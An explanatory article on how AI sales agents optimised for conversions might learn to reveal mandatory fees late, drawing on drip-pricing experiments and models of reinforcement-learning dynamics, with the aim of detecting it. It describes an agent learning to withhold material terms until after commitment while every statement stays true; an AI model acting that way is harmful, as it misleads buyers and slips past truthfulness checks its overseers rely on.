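# Detecting AI sales agents that learn to delay the disclosure of fees and terms

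## What late disclosure is and how sales agents are optimised

Late disclosure is a sales practice in which a seller reveals a mandatory fee or an unwelcome condition only after the buyer has put effort into the purchase. Advertising a low price and adding mandatory charges later is a form of late disclosure called drip pricing. Hotels, airlines and ticket agencies used late disclosure long before chatbots. Many companies now sell through AI agents, which chat with customers, recommend products and often take orders. These agents are built on language models, software that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it. Companies adjust the agents to sell more, and this might lead an agent to mention fees late even though nobody instructed it to. Everything the agent writes could still be true, so a check for false statements would miss the problem.

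For example, a hotel might charge $150 for a room and add a mandatory $35 fee for the pool and internet. A buyer asks for a room for one night in a chat, and the agent quotes $150. The buyer picks the dates, and the agent confirms that the room is available and asks for a card to secure it. The agent mentions the $35 fee, which brings the total to $185, only after the buyer has entered the card number. It then asks whether to go ahead, and the buyer agrees.

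The buyer chose this hotel and stopped looking at others based on a quoted price of $150, which was $35 too low. Yet every sentence the agent wrote was true, and the buyer saw the correct total before paying. Fees like this one are common enough that in 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission warned 22 hotel operators about leaving them out of quoted rates. Some of these fees were as high as $30 a night.

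The $150 is the headline price, the first price a buyer is given. The $185 is the total price, which is the headline price plus every charge the buyer cannot avoid. It excludes optional charges, such as a breakfast the buyer can decline. Handing over the card is the commitment point, the step after which backing out takes effort. The buyer can still back out, but must then restart the search, having given card details to a hotel they won't use. The fee is a material term, meaning a fee, condition or fact likely to affect a buyer's decision. A no-refund rule and building work beside the pool are also material terms. US and UK law each have their own wording for the idea.

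The disclosure lag is the number of turns between the first price quote and the first clear statement of a mandatory charge or other material term. Each message from either side counts as one turn. In the example, the agent quotes the price in the second turn and states the fee in the sixth, so the lag is four. The belief gap is the difference between what the buyer thinks the total price is at the commitment point and what it actually is, which is $35 in the example. The two often occur together, but a regular guest who remembers the fee from last year has no belief gap, however late the agent mentions it.

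A buyer can also underestimate the total price when the agent discloses every fee at the start. Suppose the agent's first reply had been "$150 plus a mandatory $35 fee". This is partitioned pricing, which shows a price in separate parts that the buyer must add up. A hurried buyer might remember only the $150. Some writers use "drip pricing" and "partitioned pricing" as synonyms, which is unhelpful when the question is about timing, because a partitioned price can be fully disclosed in the first message.

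### Lies, omissions and innocent delays

To find the fault in the hotel conversation, a reviewer has to look at the order of events, particularly what the buyer had already done when the fee came up. If the agent had instead answered the first question with "$150, no other charges", a reviewer could catch the false statement by comparing it with the hotel's price list. If the agent had never mentioned the fee and the buyer had learned of it at the front desk, a reviewer could catch the permanent omission by searching the transcript for the fee. Neither check works on the original conversation.

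Not every late disclosure of a fee is a fault, though. Many cities in Italy, Spain and Greece tax hotel guests, and an agent cannot work out a tax that depends on the length of the stay until it has the dates, but it can still warn that there is a tax. Once the buyer supplies the missing fact, the agent no longer has a reason to wait. Suppose the hotel charged its $35 fee only at weekends. The agent would learn the dates in the third turn and could state the fee in the fourth, when it says the room is available. The missing dates would explain the first two of the four turns of lag, but not why the agent asked for a card before it mentioned the fee.

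The software's design can also cause a delay. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a commercial sales agent that uses separate tools to search the catalogue, check availability and fetch the site's policies. If a hotel using a similar system listed its mandatory fee in the policies instead of in the room listing, the agent might not find the fee until it opened the policies at the booking stage. The buyer would be just as misled, but the remedy would be to move a database entry, and retraining the agent would be wasted effort. "Late disclosure" should therefore describe what happened in a conversation and not why it happened, which is harder to establish.

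### Companies that sell through AI agents

Walmart, the largest US retailer, has an assistant called Sparky in its shopping app. On Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, chief executive John Furner told analysts that customers who use Sparky have an average order value about 35% higher than those who do not. David Guggina, who runs the US business, added that roughly half of the app's users had tried Sparky and that it "drives them to build bigger baskets". The comparison does not establish that Sparky causes larger orders, because customers chose whether to use it, and someone with a long shopping list has more reason to open it. Sparky may account for some of the 35% difference, but it is impossible to tell how much from this figure alone.

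In May, Furner reported that Sparky's weekly users had more than doubled within a quarter (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). By November, Walmart was putting the difference in basket size at 40%, and *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) again presented this as an effect of the assistant. These figures don't concern fees and are not evidence that Sparky mentions anything late, but they show why a retailer would want to tune such an assistant for sales.

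Tannenbaum's company, which makes Javo, ran a randomised experiment on 100 websites from May to September 2026, including 12 hotel and resort sites and 10 that rent out holiday homes. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors, most of them to no agent, Javo, or an agent running on a leading general-purpose model. Twenty of the sites also had a group served by human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The company was measuring its own product, but because assignment was random and the average includes visitors who never opened the chat, keen shoppers being more likely to use the agent cannot explain the result. The 10% is not a corrected version of Walmart's 35%, which is for order size among buyers rather than revenue across all visitors.

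### Four ways to optimise a sales agent

Companies optimise an agent by changing something about it, measuring a number, and keeping the changes that raise that number. For a sales agent, the number is often the conversion rate, which is the share of visitors who buy or of conversations that end in a purchase. Two of the four main methods change only the text or settings around the language model. The other two change the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce next.

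The cheapest method is to write instructions. Before a conversation starts, the operator's software gives the model a text called the system prompt, which the buyer normally does not see. In Tannenbaum's experiment, the prompt listed the offers the agent could make, the tone it should take and the rules for escalating a conversation. A hotel could use its prompt to require the full $185 in the first quote, or to tell the agent not to mention the fee until booking. A new prompt takes effect at once, without changing the model's weights. An investigator who obtains the prompt can read the instructions directly.

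A/B testing helps an operator who does not know which script sells better. The software shows one script to a random half of visitors and another to the rest, and the operator keeps whichever converts more. One script might open with $185 and the other with $150. Here too the model learns nothing, since the selection happens outside it. But the operator's intentions matter less than they do with a single handwritten prompt. An operator who tries many scripts and looks only at the conversion rate could adopt one that discloses the fee late without noticing that it does.

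Fine-tuning on successful conversations changes the model's weights. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a real conversation up to the seller's reply, and training makes that reply more likely. Javo began as Qwen3-32B, a model with freely downloadable weights. Tannenbaum drew the training material from 4.6 million commercial conversations with a median length of ten turns. A model trained this way copies the sellers' habits as well as their skill, so if they tended to mention fees after taking the customer's card details, the model would too.

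A second stage then trained Javo directly on signs of success. Tannenbaum assembled 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before a sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Training pushed the model towards the preferred replies. It also included 34,000 examples meant to teach limits: no discounts or terms absent from the site's policy, no product claims absent from the catalogue, an admission of being an AI when a customer asks, and a handover to a human on request. A filter checked prices and policy statements against the site's data before the customer saw them. For example, a quote of $150 would pass if the hotel's data gave that as the room rate. The limits and the filter restrict what the agent may state but do not settle when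 it must state it.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning. Instead of imitating replies that somebody else wrote, the model writes its own and receives a reward, the number that the training process pushes the agent to increase, such as completed sales. Replies that earn more become more likely. Over many rounds the agent acquires a policy, a learned tendency to act one way or another in a given situation. (The word has nothing to do with a shop's returns policy.) Meta's advertising business offers a well-documented case. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with a model that imitated good advertisements. They took past campaigns in which only the wording of an ad had varied, and used them to train a second model to score wording by how well it attracted clicks. The ad-writing model then trained to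 maximise the average value of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

where x is the advertiser's original text, y is the new version and r is the score. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and the last term penalises long-winded ads. The weights β and α set how much each penalty counts.

In a ten-week randomised test with about 35,000 advertisers, the resulting model raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with the imitating model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Meta ultimately wanted purchases, but they rewarded clicks because purchases are rare and make a noisy signal. Their model writes advertisements and does not talk to buyers.

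*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used reinforcement learning to train a conversational system that approaches customers in Douyin, its Chinese video app. For each customer message, the model writes a group of candidate replies, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Much of the scoring comes from a judge model, a language model that scores another model's conversation against written criteria. Here the criteria included naturalness, consistency with the customer's profile and faithfulness to what the customer had asked. Sales were not among the rewards, yet conversion rose by 16.53% in two-week tests on live traffic. *SalesLoop* (2026) does use real purchases as the reward, in monthly updates, but it ranks potential customers for sales staff and does not talk to them. Of all these systems,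 Javo comes closest to an agent that learned how to talk from what sold, and it learned from preference pairs rather than by trial and error on live customers.

An agent that learns to conduct whole sales conversations by trial and error needs customers to practise on. Real customers are slow to answer and expensive to lose, so developers can instead use a simulated buyer, a language model that plays the customer in training or testing. Tannenbaum notes that on the English part of SalesLLM, a public sales benchmark, models' scores with two different simulated buyers had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model that sells well to one may do badly with the other.

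Real agents usually combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell why an agent discloses a fee late. If the cause is a prompt or a script, there is a document to examine, but if it is the model's weights, an investigator has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Tannenbaum's experiment partly separates the two. Javo and the rival agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had the same prompt, tools and filter, and Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher among visitors who engaged with the chat. The difference must come from the models, but not necessarily from the sales training, because Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 were different models before that training began. The published results also don't show whether the timing of Javo's disclosures contributed. Tannenbaum reports that product returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance, but a buyer who learns of the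 $35 fee after giving card details and pays it without protest would not appear in any of those counts.

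## What experiments show about fees revealed late

Training an agent to sell will push it to disclose fees late only if doing so increases sales. Researchers have tested whether it does on websites and in laboratories, usually by showing some buyers a fee at the start and others the same fee near the end. In the largest test, revealing the fee late raised revenue by about a fifth, but another large field experiment found no net gain.

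### The StubHub experiment

StubHub is a US website for reselling concert and sports tickets. Sellers set a list price, and StubHub adds a buyer fee of about 15%, plus shipping where it applies. From January 2014 the site displayed all-inclusive prices. In August 2015 it tried revealing the fees late to half of its US visitors. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results.

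The experiment covered several million users. When visitors first opened an event page, StubHub randomly assigned their browser to one of two groups. The upfront group saw the full price of every ticket, along with prominent notices that it included all fees. The late group saw only list prices until they chose a ticket and reached the checkout page, where they saw the total and could still leave without paying. Both groups chose from the same tickets at the same underlying prices.

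The randomisation had two faults. The software put everyone who logged in during the first half hour in the late group, and it split users of one browser and operating system unevenly between the groups. Blake and colleagues dropped the affected users, about a third of the traffic, and report that including them would not change the main results.

The late group spent 20.6% more per visitor than the upfront group, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Most of the difference came from visitors in the late group being 14.1% more likely to buy anything. Those who did buy also spent 5.4% more. The two effects multiply to about 20.3%, nearly the whole difference.

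Buyers in the late group spent the extra 5.4% on better seats. They bought 2.3% fewer seats each but were more likely to choose rows A to D, which are usually closest to the stage. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding the fee makes good seats look like better value than they are. Suppose a fan wants to spend $100 in total. With upfront fees, the fan picks a ticket with a list price of $87, which the site displays at about $100. With late fees, the fan picks a ticket listed at $100 and sees a total of $115 at checkout.

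Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to buyers trading up to more expensive tickets. The true share is probably higher, because revealing fees late also drew in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. If those people chose cheaper tickets, as one would expect, they lowered the average ticket price.

In StubHub's click records, 28.0% of the late group clicked on a ticket on the event page, against 23.6% of the upfront group. At checkout, 18.5% of the late group completed the purchase, against 33.4% of the upfront group. Plenty of people noticed the fee and left, but StubHub still had higher sales with late fees because many more people reached the checkout. An operator who looked only at the checkout would have wrongly concluded that late fees reduced sales.

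The two groups in this design were competing for the same tickets, so if revealing fees late merely made people buy sooner, it would have left fewer tickets for the upfront group and exaggerated the effect. An earlier StubHub experiment avoids this problem. In 2012 the company showed full prices upfront for 33 randomly chosen Major League Soccer matches and revealed fees late for 66 others, so everyone looking at a given match saw the same format. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy when the fees were upfront. The estimate is noisy (p = 0.076) and may partly reflect fans switching to matches that only looked cheaper, but it is close to the 2015 result.

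On 1 September 2015, right after the second experiment, StubHub began revealing fees late across its whole site. Sellers adapted by listing relatively more front-row tickets, and the share of listings with round base prices rose by about five percentage points. Nine years later, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over hidden fees, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

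### Where the gain disappears

*To Buy or not to Buy* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, 2019) reports a field experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain's online shop, some of whom did not see the surcharge for 3D films until checkout. As at StubHub, these customers were more likely to start a purchase and more likely to drop out once they saw the surcharge. Unlike at StubHub, the two effects cancelled out, so hiding the surcharge did not increase ticket sales.

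Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues argued that late fees have little effect online, because leaving takes one click and shoppers often have a single product in mind. The StubHub experiment seriously weakens the first reason, since leaving was just as easy there. The second reason may still be right. Someone who wants to see a particular film has little to compare, while a StubHub user has to choose among many seats, and late fees distort each comparison. A hotel search looks more like StubHub in this respect, though neither experiment tested hotels.

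An experiment that the UK consultancy Dectech ran with 1,059 people in July 2025 appears to point the other way. In its report, *Drip Pricing*, one group saw a base price, such as £82.80, and then a 10% charge before payment. The late charge lowered people's stated likelihood of buying by more than the price rise alone would explain. This fits the large number of customers who left at StubHub's checkout. The experiment does not show how many extra customers a low opening price attracts, and Dectech acknowledges that for some brands they will make up for those who drop out. The purchases were also hypothetical, and people may find it easier to abandon an imaginary purchase than a real one.

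Together, these studies suggest that revealing a fee late attracts buyers at the start and loses some at the end, and that the seller gains when it attracts more buyers than it loses. The balance depends on the product, so there is no general figure for how much late disclosure is worth.

### Laboratory markets

A laboratory experiment can measure whether buyers made a bad choice, which a shop's records cannot. In 2009 the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK consumer regulator, commissioned such an experiment from Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace, described in University College London's *Applied research leading to the regulation of drip pricing*. The 166 participants could buy several units of a good from two shops, and each visit to a shop cost them something. Each participant saw plain unit prices and two of five other formats, which included "3 for the price of 2", time-limited offers and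 drip pricing.

Drip pricing did the most damage, cutting 25% of consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. *Price framing*, the academic version by Huck, Schmid and Wallace, explains that buyers saw the dripped price in three parts during the purchase. Out-Law News' *Consumers bamboozled by retail pricing, finds OFT research* reported at the time that the most common mistake was to buy at the first shop when its price was high enough to make visiting the second worthwhile.

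In that experiment a computer drew the prices at random, but real sellers choose their fees, and buyers can try to guess what they will choose. Rasch, Thöne and Wenzel (2020), in *Drip pricing and its regulation*, therefore had people play the sellers as well as the buyers. They recruited 216 participants, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 54 to each of four versions of a market with two sellers and one buyer. Each item cost the seller 10 units of play money and was worth 35 to the buyer, who had to buy from one of the two sellers. The market ran for 20 rounds, with participants rematched each round.

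In the simplest version, sellers posted one total price. In the basic drip version, each seller set a base price and a mandatory fee of up to 10. The buyer saw both base prices, picked a seller and learned that seller's fee. The buyer could accept the offer or pay 2 units to see the other seller's fee. Rasch and colleagues also tested a fee cap of 20. In another version, each seller's cap was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and the buyer did not know which.

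Sellers in the basic drip version competed on the base price but hardly on the fee. The average base price was 8.06, below the cost of the item, and the average fee was 8.89, close to the maximum. In theory, competition should have returned all of the fee revenue to buyers through lower base prices, but it returned only part. The average total was 16.96, compared with 15.37 when sellers posted one price. Profits were almost 40% higher, and buyers' surplus was about 10% lower.

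Yet the buyers in this version chose sensibly. They knew the cap, guessed that both sellers would charge close to it, and picked the lower base price, which was the right choice 87% of the time. When the cap was 20, sellers cut base prices below zero on average, and the total price was not significantly different from that in the one-price market.

Buyers did worse when they did not know the fee cap, choosing the more expensive seller in 21% of purchases, and in more than 35% when the two sellers had different caps. Sellers who could charge a large fee tended to post a lower base price, and this kept misleading buyers. Late disclosure seems most harmful when the buyer cannot guess the fee. A traveller who has never heard of hotel fees, for example, cannot allow for the $35 or so that every hotel in town adds.

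Rasch and colleagues treat the one-price market as a stand-in for a law against drip pricing. If it is a fair stand-in, a ban helps buyers, though by less than StubHub's 20% might suggest. The two experiments measure different things. StubHub compared two formats on one site, and a visitor who saw full prices there could have gone to a rival whose prices looked lower, whereas a law would apply to the rivals too.

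There is less evidence on how actual all-in pricing laws have worked. The UK government's *Estimating the prevalence and impact of drip pricing* found that 46% of 525 online and app sellers had at least one dripped fee, excluding delivery. In an assessment of possible new rules, the UK government estimated that drip pricing leads to £0.6 billion to £3.5 billion in extra online spending a year. That range is very wide, and it doesn't measure how much money any rule saved.

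### Buyers who keep the dearer option

In StubHub's experiment, the late group saw the fee later and as a separate item, while the upfront group saw a single total. Some of the 20.6% could therefore come from partitioned pricing rather than from the delay. Morwitz, Greenleaf and Johnson (1998) found in *Divide and Prosper* that splitting a price lowered the total that people remembered and increased demand.

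*Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing* (Santana, Dallas and Morwitz, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing, because its comparison group saw the charges listed separately beneath the base price. However, the charges were for optional extras, such as bags and seats, and were not mandatory.

In the first study, 408 people recruited online chose between two airlines for a beach holiday. One charged $194 plus extra for bags and reserved seats, and the other charged $239 with everything included. Half saw the extra charges from the start, and half saw them only after choosing the $194 fare. With the extras added, the $194 fare was more expensive for most people who needed luggage. Participants had a $300 budget and earned a cent for every dollar they didn't spend, so mistakes cost them money. Before finishing, everyone saw the full total and could start over.

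When charges were revealed late, 54.5% of participants initially chose the $194 airline, compared with 11.7% when charges were shown upfront. Some then changed their minds, but 36.5% of the late group still ended up with it, compared with 10.2% of the upfront group. Almost a quarter of the late group paid more than they needed to. The same pattern appeared in four further studies, two of which involved hotels.

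| Study | Participants | Kept the lower base price (late / upfront) | Paid more than necessary (late / upfront) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, flights | 408 | 36.5% / 10.2% | 24.5% / 7.8% |
| 1b, flights, no bonus | 397 | 41.8% / 15.3% | 17.9% / 8.7% |
| 1c, hotels | 93 | 31.9% / 6.5% | 27.7% / 6.5% |
| 2, flights | 805 | 19.3% / 6.8% | 10.7% / 5.6% |
| 4, hotels | 400 | 21.1% / 8.6% | 11.2% / 5.1% |

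Because Santana and colleagues set the prices so that the option that looked cheaper would usually cost more in total, these percentages don't estimate how often real shoppers overpay. But every participant in these five studies saw the total, so the results do undermine the common defence that drip pricing can't harm buyers who see the total before paying.

Santana and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which dripping a mandatory charge backfired compared with showing a partitioned price. Dripping led people to estimate the total more accurately, but it also made them less willing to buy and more likely to feel deceived. A buyer can therefore have a small belief gap and still resent how the seller revealed the price.

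### Why buyers don't walk away

The simplest explanation is that some people don't expect a fee or don't notice it. This explains much of what happens at the start of a purchase, and the surge in users leaving at StubHub's checkout suggests that the fee surprised many of them. But inattention is a poor explanation of what happens at the end, because in three of the flight studies, participants watched a running total go up with each extra they added, and many still kept the more expensive ticket.

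Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which the first price sets the buyer's idea of what the item costs and later information shifts that idea too little. A related explanation, proposed in the paper on the Office of Fair Trading experiment, is that once people decide to buy, they imagine already owning the item, and giving it up feels like a loss. StubHub's data are compatible with either explanation. The tickets that the late group first clicked on were almost 19% more expensive than the upfront group's, and by the time of purchase the gap had shrunk to just under 7%. But the same pattern would appear if buyers just didn't want to search again, and neither experiment separates these possibilities.

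The best-supported explanation for why people accept fees revealed late is that they are reluctant to restart the search. In the first flight study, people who stuck with the fare that had looked cheap guessed that starting over would take about five and a half minutes, but those who did start over took about 75 seconds. Those who stayed also expected that restarting would save them $15 on average, while those who restarted saved $26.

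Santana and colleagues tested this directly in study 2. When participants could start over, half of them saw a one-sentence reminder of the other airline's price and what it included. Among people in the late group who had first picked the cheap-looking fare, the reminder raised the share who started over from 47.0% to 63.1% and cut the share who overpaid from 39.4% to 16.0%. With the reminder, the late group as a whole made no more mistakes than the upfront group. It is less clear why the reminder worked, since it both saved people the trouble of looking and showed them how much they stood to gain.

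People may also stay because they assume that every seller charges similar fees. In study 4, Santana and colleagues gave participants an invented news article saying either that fees were similar across companies or that they varied. The article changed what people in the late group believed but not what they chose. People who kept the cheap-looking hotel were more likely to think that all hotels charge similar fees, but they may have adopted this belief afterwards to justify their choice.

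There is surprisingly weak support for the popular explanation that people stay with a purchase after late fees appear because of the time and effort they have already spent. If that were the reason, they should become steadily less willing to start over as the purchase goes on. Santana and colleagues offered participants a chance to restart an airline booking after each extra. Willingness to restart dropped at the end but did not decline steadily, and the researchers call the evidence mixed. A booking with only a few screens may be too short to test the idea properly.

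The last explanation is that people try to stay consistent with a first yes. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied the "low-ball" technique, in which someone gets agreement to a request and only then reveals a drawback. They asked students to take part in an experiment that started at seven in the morning, but told some of them the time only after they had agreed. These students were more likely to agree to come at that hour than those who were told the time first. The students had put in little effort and had no alternative to search for, so the act of agreeing seems to have had an effect of its own.

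In Study 3, Santana and colleagues looked for a similar effect in shopping. Of 402 participants, half chose a flight themselves, and the rest watched a fictional customer called Alex make the typical choice. When the charges were revealed late, people who had chosen the cheap-looking fare rated the decision at 3.48 out of 7, while those who watched Alex rated it at 2.55. So people defend their own bad choices a little. But nobody in this study could start over, so it does not show that defending a choice makes people keep it.

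Late disclosure may not make buyers any more reluctant to change their choice. In the first flight study, 25.2% of people who saw the charges late started over, compared with 6.8% of those who saw them upfront. Most people in both groups kept their first choice. The late charges did harm by changing what people chose first.

### Whether buyers learn, and whether they hold it against the seller

Buyers' experience seems to reduce the effect of late fees, but not by much. At StubHub, late fees raised spending by 21.5% among browsers with no recorded earlier visits and by 15.1% among those with ten or more. The regular visitors may have differed in other ways, such as income, and cookies undercount visits because people delete them.

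A better test came after StubHub began showing fees late to everyone. Buyers in the late group had had up to ten days to get used to this, while buyers in the upfront group had only just started seeing fees late. If the late group had learned to allow for the fees, it should now have spent less per purchase than the upfront group. Blake and colleagues found no difference in spending over the following three months.

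In the Düsseldorf laboratory market that Rasch and colleagues ran, buyers learned over 20 rounds to stop checking the second seller's fee. Almost 40% paid to check it at the beginning, and very few did by the end. Stopping was sensible where both sellers had the same known cap. Santana and colleagues had participants book two one-way flights in succession, and experience with the first booking did not fully protect them against late fees in the second.

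Buyers often resent fees that are revealed late. In the Office of Fair Trading experiment, participants wrote that they still bought the good but "felt cheated and annoyed", according to Out-Law News. In the first flight study, satisfaction was 5.39 out of 7 when charges were revealed late and 5.83 when they were shown upfront. In a follow-up, Santana and colleagues found lower satisfaction even among people for whom the fare that looked cheaper really was cheaper. Which?, a UK consumer group, warns that dripped fees erode trust in online markets.

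This resentment is harder to find in what people do next. Over the following twelve months, StubHub's late-group buyers were 3.3% less likely to abandon the site than upfront-group buyers. That comparison is hard to interpret because revealing fees late also changed who became a buyer. Among people who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they then bought anything, the difference in return rates was 0.65% and not statistically significant. StubHub sells tickets that may be hard to find elsewhere, so a hotel with twenty competitors might fare worse. Still, a company that watched only for a drop in repeat business could take a long time to notice that its fees were being revealed late.

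### From web pages to conversations

None of these experiments involved a sales conversation, and there are reasons to expect both weaker and stronger effects in one. On StubHub, users in the late group who wanted to compare totals had to work out the fee for each ticket or take each one to checkout. Many went back and forth, and the late group was 56% more likely to look at more than one listing. A buyer in a chat can ask "what does each of these cost with all fees?" and, if the agent answers fully, get every total in the next message. Late fees should therefore be less effective in a chat, at least on buyers who think to ask.

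On the other hand, an agent can discuss a single room, and the buyer may never see another, whereas a web page shows its alternatives whether or not the seller wants the buyer to see them. An agent can also answer hesitation with a new argument for going ahead, which a checkout page cannot do. In a chat, the buyer has typically said yes to a person or to something that writes like one, which is closer to Cialdini's set-up than clicking on a row of seats is. Whether people feel bound by a yes they gave to a machine is an open question.

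The hotel agent could easily give the study 2 reminder in a conversation. When it reveals the $35 fee, it could add that the hotel next door costs $170 in total. But an agent built to sell rooms for one hotel has no commercial reason to volunteer that price, and may not have it.

An operator could measure the effect of timing in chat cheaply by keeping the model, the room and the $185 total the same and randomly varying only the turn in which the agent states the fee. Tannenbaum's experiment already assigned website visitors randomly to different agents. The operator would need to count everyone who opened the chat, including those who left on seeing $185 in the first reply, because that was the stage at which StubHub lost customers under upfront pricing. Asking buyers at the commitment point what they expect to pay would also help, since sales figures alone don't show whether a buyer accepted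 the fee or never noticed it.

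## How an agent rewarded for sales could learn to delay a fee

If late disclosure sells more rooms, training that rewards sales will favour it, even if nobody at the hotel thinks about when the agent mentions the fee. Because a language model's replies vary, an agent with no instructions about the $35 fee will sometimes include it in the first quote and sometimes mention it later, and reinforcement learning can favour whichever earns more reward. Whether the agent develops a habit of delaying the fee depends on what the reward counts and how the agent behaved before training.

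### The arithmetic of one booking

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hotel earns $40 from each booking, and the training process uses that amount as the reward. If 10% of visitors book when the agent states the fee in its first quote, and 12% book when it waits until it has their card details, the average reward per visitor is 0.10 × $40 = $4.00 with early disclosure and 0.12 × $40 = $4.80 with late disclosure. A gap of this size is plausible, since StubHub users who saw fees late were 14.1% more likely to buy, but the German cinema experiment found no gain.

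Now suppose the agent delays the fee in a share p of its conversations, so that its average reward is 4.00 + 0.80p. In a simplified model, the agent has one adjustable score for each of the two behaviours, and a higher score makes a behaviour more frequent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by an AI safety research group, shows that training changes each score, on average, in proportion to two things multiplied together. One is how often the agent tries the behaviour. The other is the behaviour's advantage, meaning how much more it earns than the agent's current average. Late disclosure has an advantage of 4.80 − (4.00 + 0.80p), which is 0.80(1 − p). Multiplying by p gives

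$$\text{expected update} \;\propto\; p(1-p)\times(4.80-4.00)$$

The update is largest when the agent delays half the time. It shrinks towards zero when the agent almost never delays, because training then has hardly any late disclosures to reward. At p = 0.3 the update is about 21 times as large as at p = 0.01.

When p is small, the frequency of the behaviour changes even more slowly than the score. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out that ordinary training of this kind changes the scores, and that converting a change in score into a change in probability brings in the probabilities a second time. With two behaviours, this multiplies the change by another factor of p(1 − p). An agent that starts by delaying 1% of the time therefore needs about 30 times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%.

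### Why the starting point matters

Real training also works from samples. Suppose the agent holds a batch of 16 practice conversations before each update. If it delays the fee with probability 0.01, about 15% of batches will contain at least one delay (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The other 85% provide no direct evidence about delaying. If the probability starts at 0.3, nearly every batch will contain a delay.

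Even then, one batch is weak evidence of which behaviour is better. Each conversation earns either $40 or nothing, so luck typically moves the reward by about $12, while the average advantage is 80 cents. A conventional A/B test would need roughly 3,800 conversations of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Training changes the agent before it has that much data, reinforcing whatever happened to come before a sale. The 80-cent advantage has a clear effect only as the luck averages out over many batches.

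When training uses small batches and large updates, chance can determine which behaviour an agent learns. Geodesic simulated an agent with two equally rewarded behaviours that started out equally likely. Individual runs drifted towards one or the other, depending on what the agent happened to try early on. Similarly, an agent could learn to delay fees in a market where delay brings no extra sales, and a second training run with the same settings could produce an agent that discloses them promptly.

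In another simulation, an honest method earned an average reward of 0.8 and a shortcut earned 1. When the shortcut was rare at first, the agent learned the honest method and moved to the shortcut only with further training. A hotel agent that still quotes $185 after a short training run might therefore stop after a longer one. Geodesic cautions that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. But *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a language model learned in earlier training.

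A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the KL term in Meta's ad-writing system, gives the agent's initial rate of delay a permanent effect. In the two-behaviour model, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of delay by e^(0.80/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. If β is 0.40, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4. An agent that began by delaying 1% of the time would settle at about 7%, while one that began at 30% would settle at about 76%.

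Late disclosure could also spread without causing a single extra sale. Suppose the agent's warmest replies sell best and also happen to leave the fee for later. Rewarding them would increase both the warmth and the delay. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each reply either has or lacks, the change in its frequency over one training step is

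$$\Delta p = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_{\text{with}}-\bar\omega_{\text{without}})$$

where s is 1 for a reply with the trait and 0 for a reply without it, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies the reply's probability. The bars denote averages over replies with and without the trait. The factor p(1 − p) appears again, and a trait that never occurs cannot grow.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included someone else's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in the test when the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, but not when they were right 25% of the time or less. The equation accounted closely for the change, but it required comparing the model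 before and after each step, so it could not have forecast the outcome. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The distinction matters to an operator because if the delay itself sells rooms, removing it will reduce bookings. If the agent learned to delay only because the delay happened to accompany friendly wording that sold rooms, the operator could keep the wording and move the fee to the first quote without losing bookings.

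### Which costs the reward counts

Suppose now that some of the invented hotel's guests cancel, 5% of them after early disclosure and 20% after late disclosure. Each cancellation loses the $40 and costs another $20 in card charges and staff time. The reward per visitor becomes $4.00 − 0.10 × 0.05 × $60 = $3.70 with early disclosure and $4.80 − 0.12 × 0.20 × $60 = $3.36 with late disclosure, so the agent now has an incentive to state the fee early. If the early cancellation rate stays at 5%, the two rewards are equal when about 15% of guests cancel after late disclosure.

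This reversal happens only if cancellations affect the reward. Guests behave the same way in every row below, and only the operator's accounting differs.

| What the reward counts | Early disclosure | Late disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Every booking | $4.00 | $4.80 |
| Bookings that guests don't cancel | $3.80 | $3.84 |
| Bookings and the $20 costs, with half the cancellations arriving too late to count | $3.85 | $4.08 |
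| Bookings and the full cost of every cancellation | $3.70 | $3.36 |

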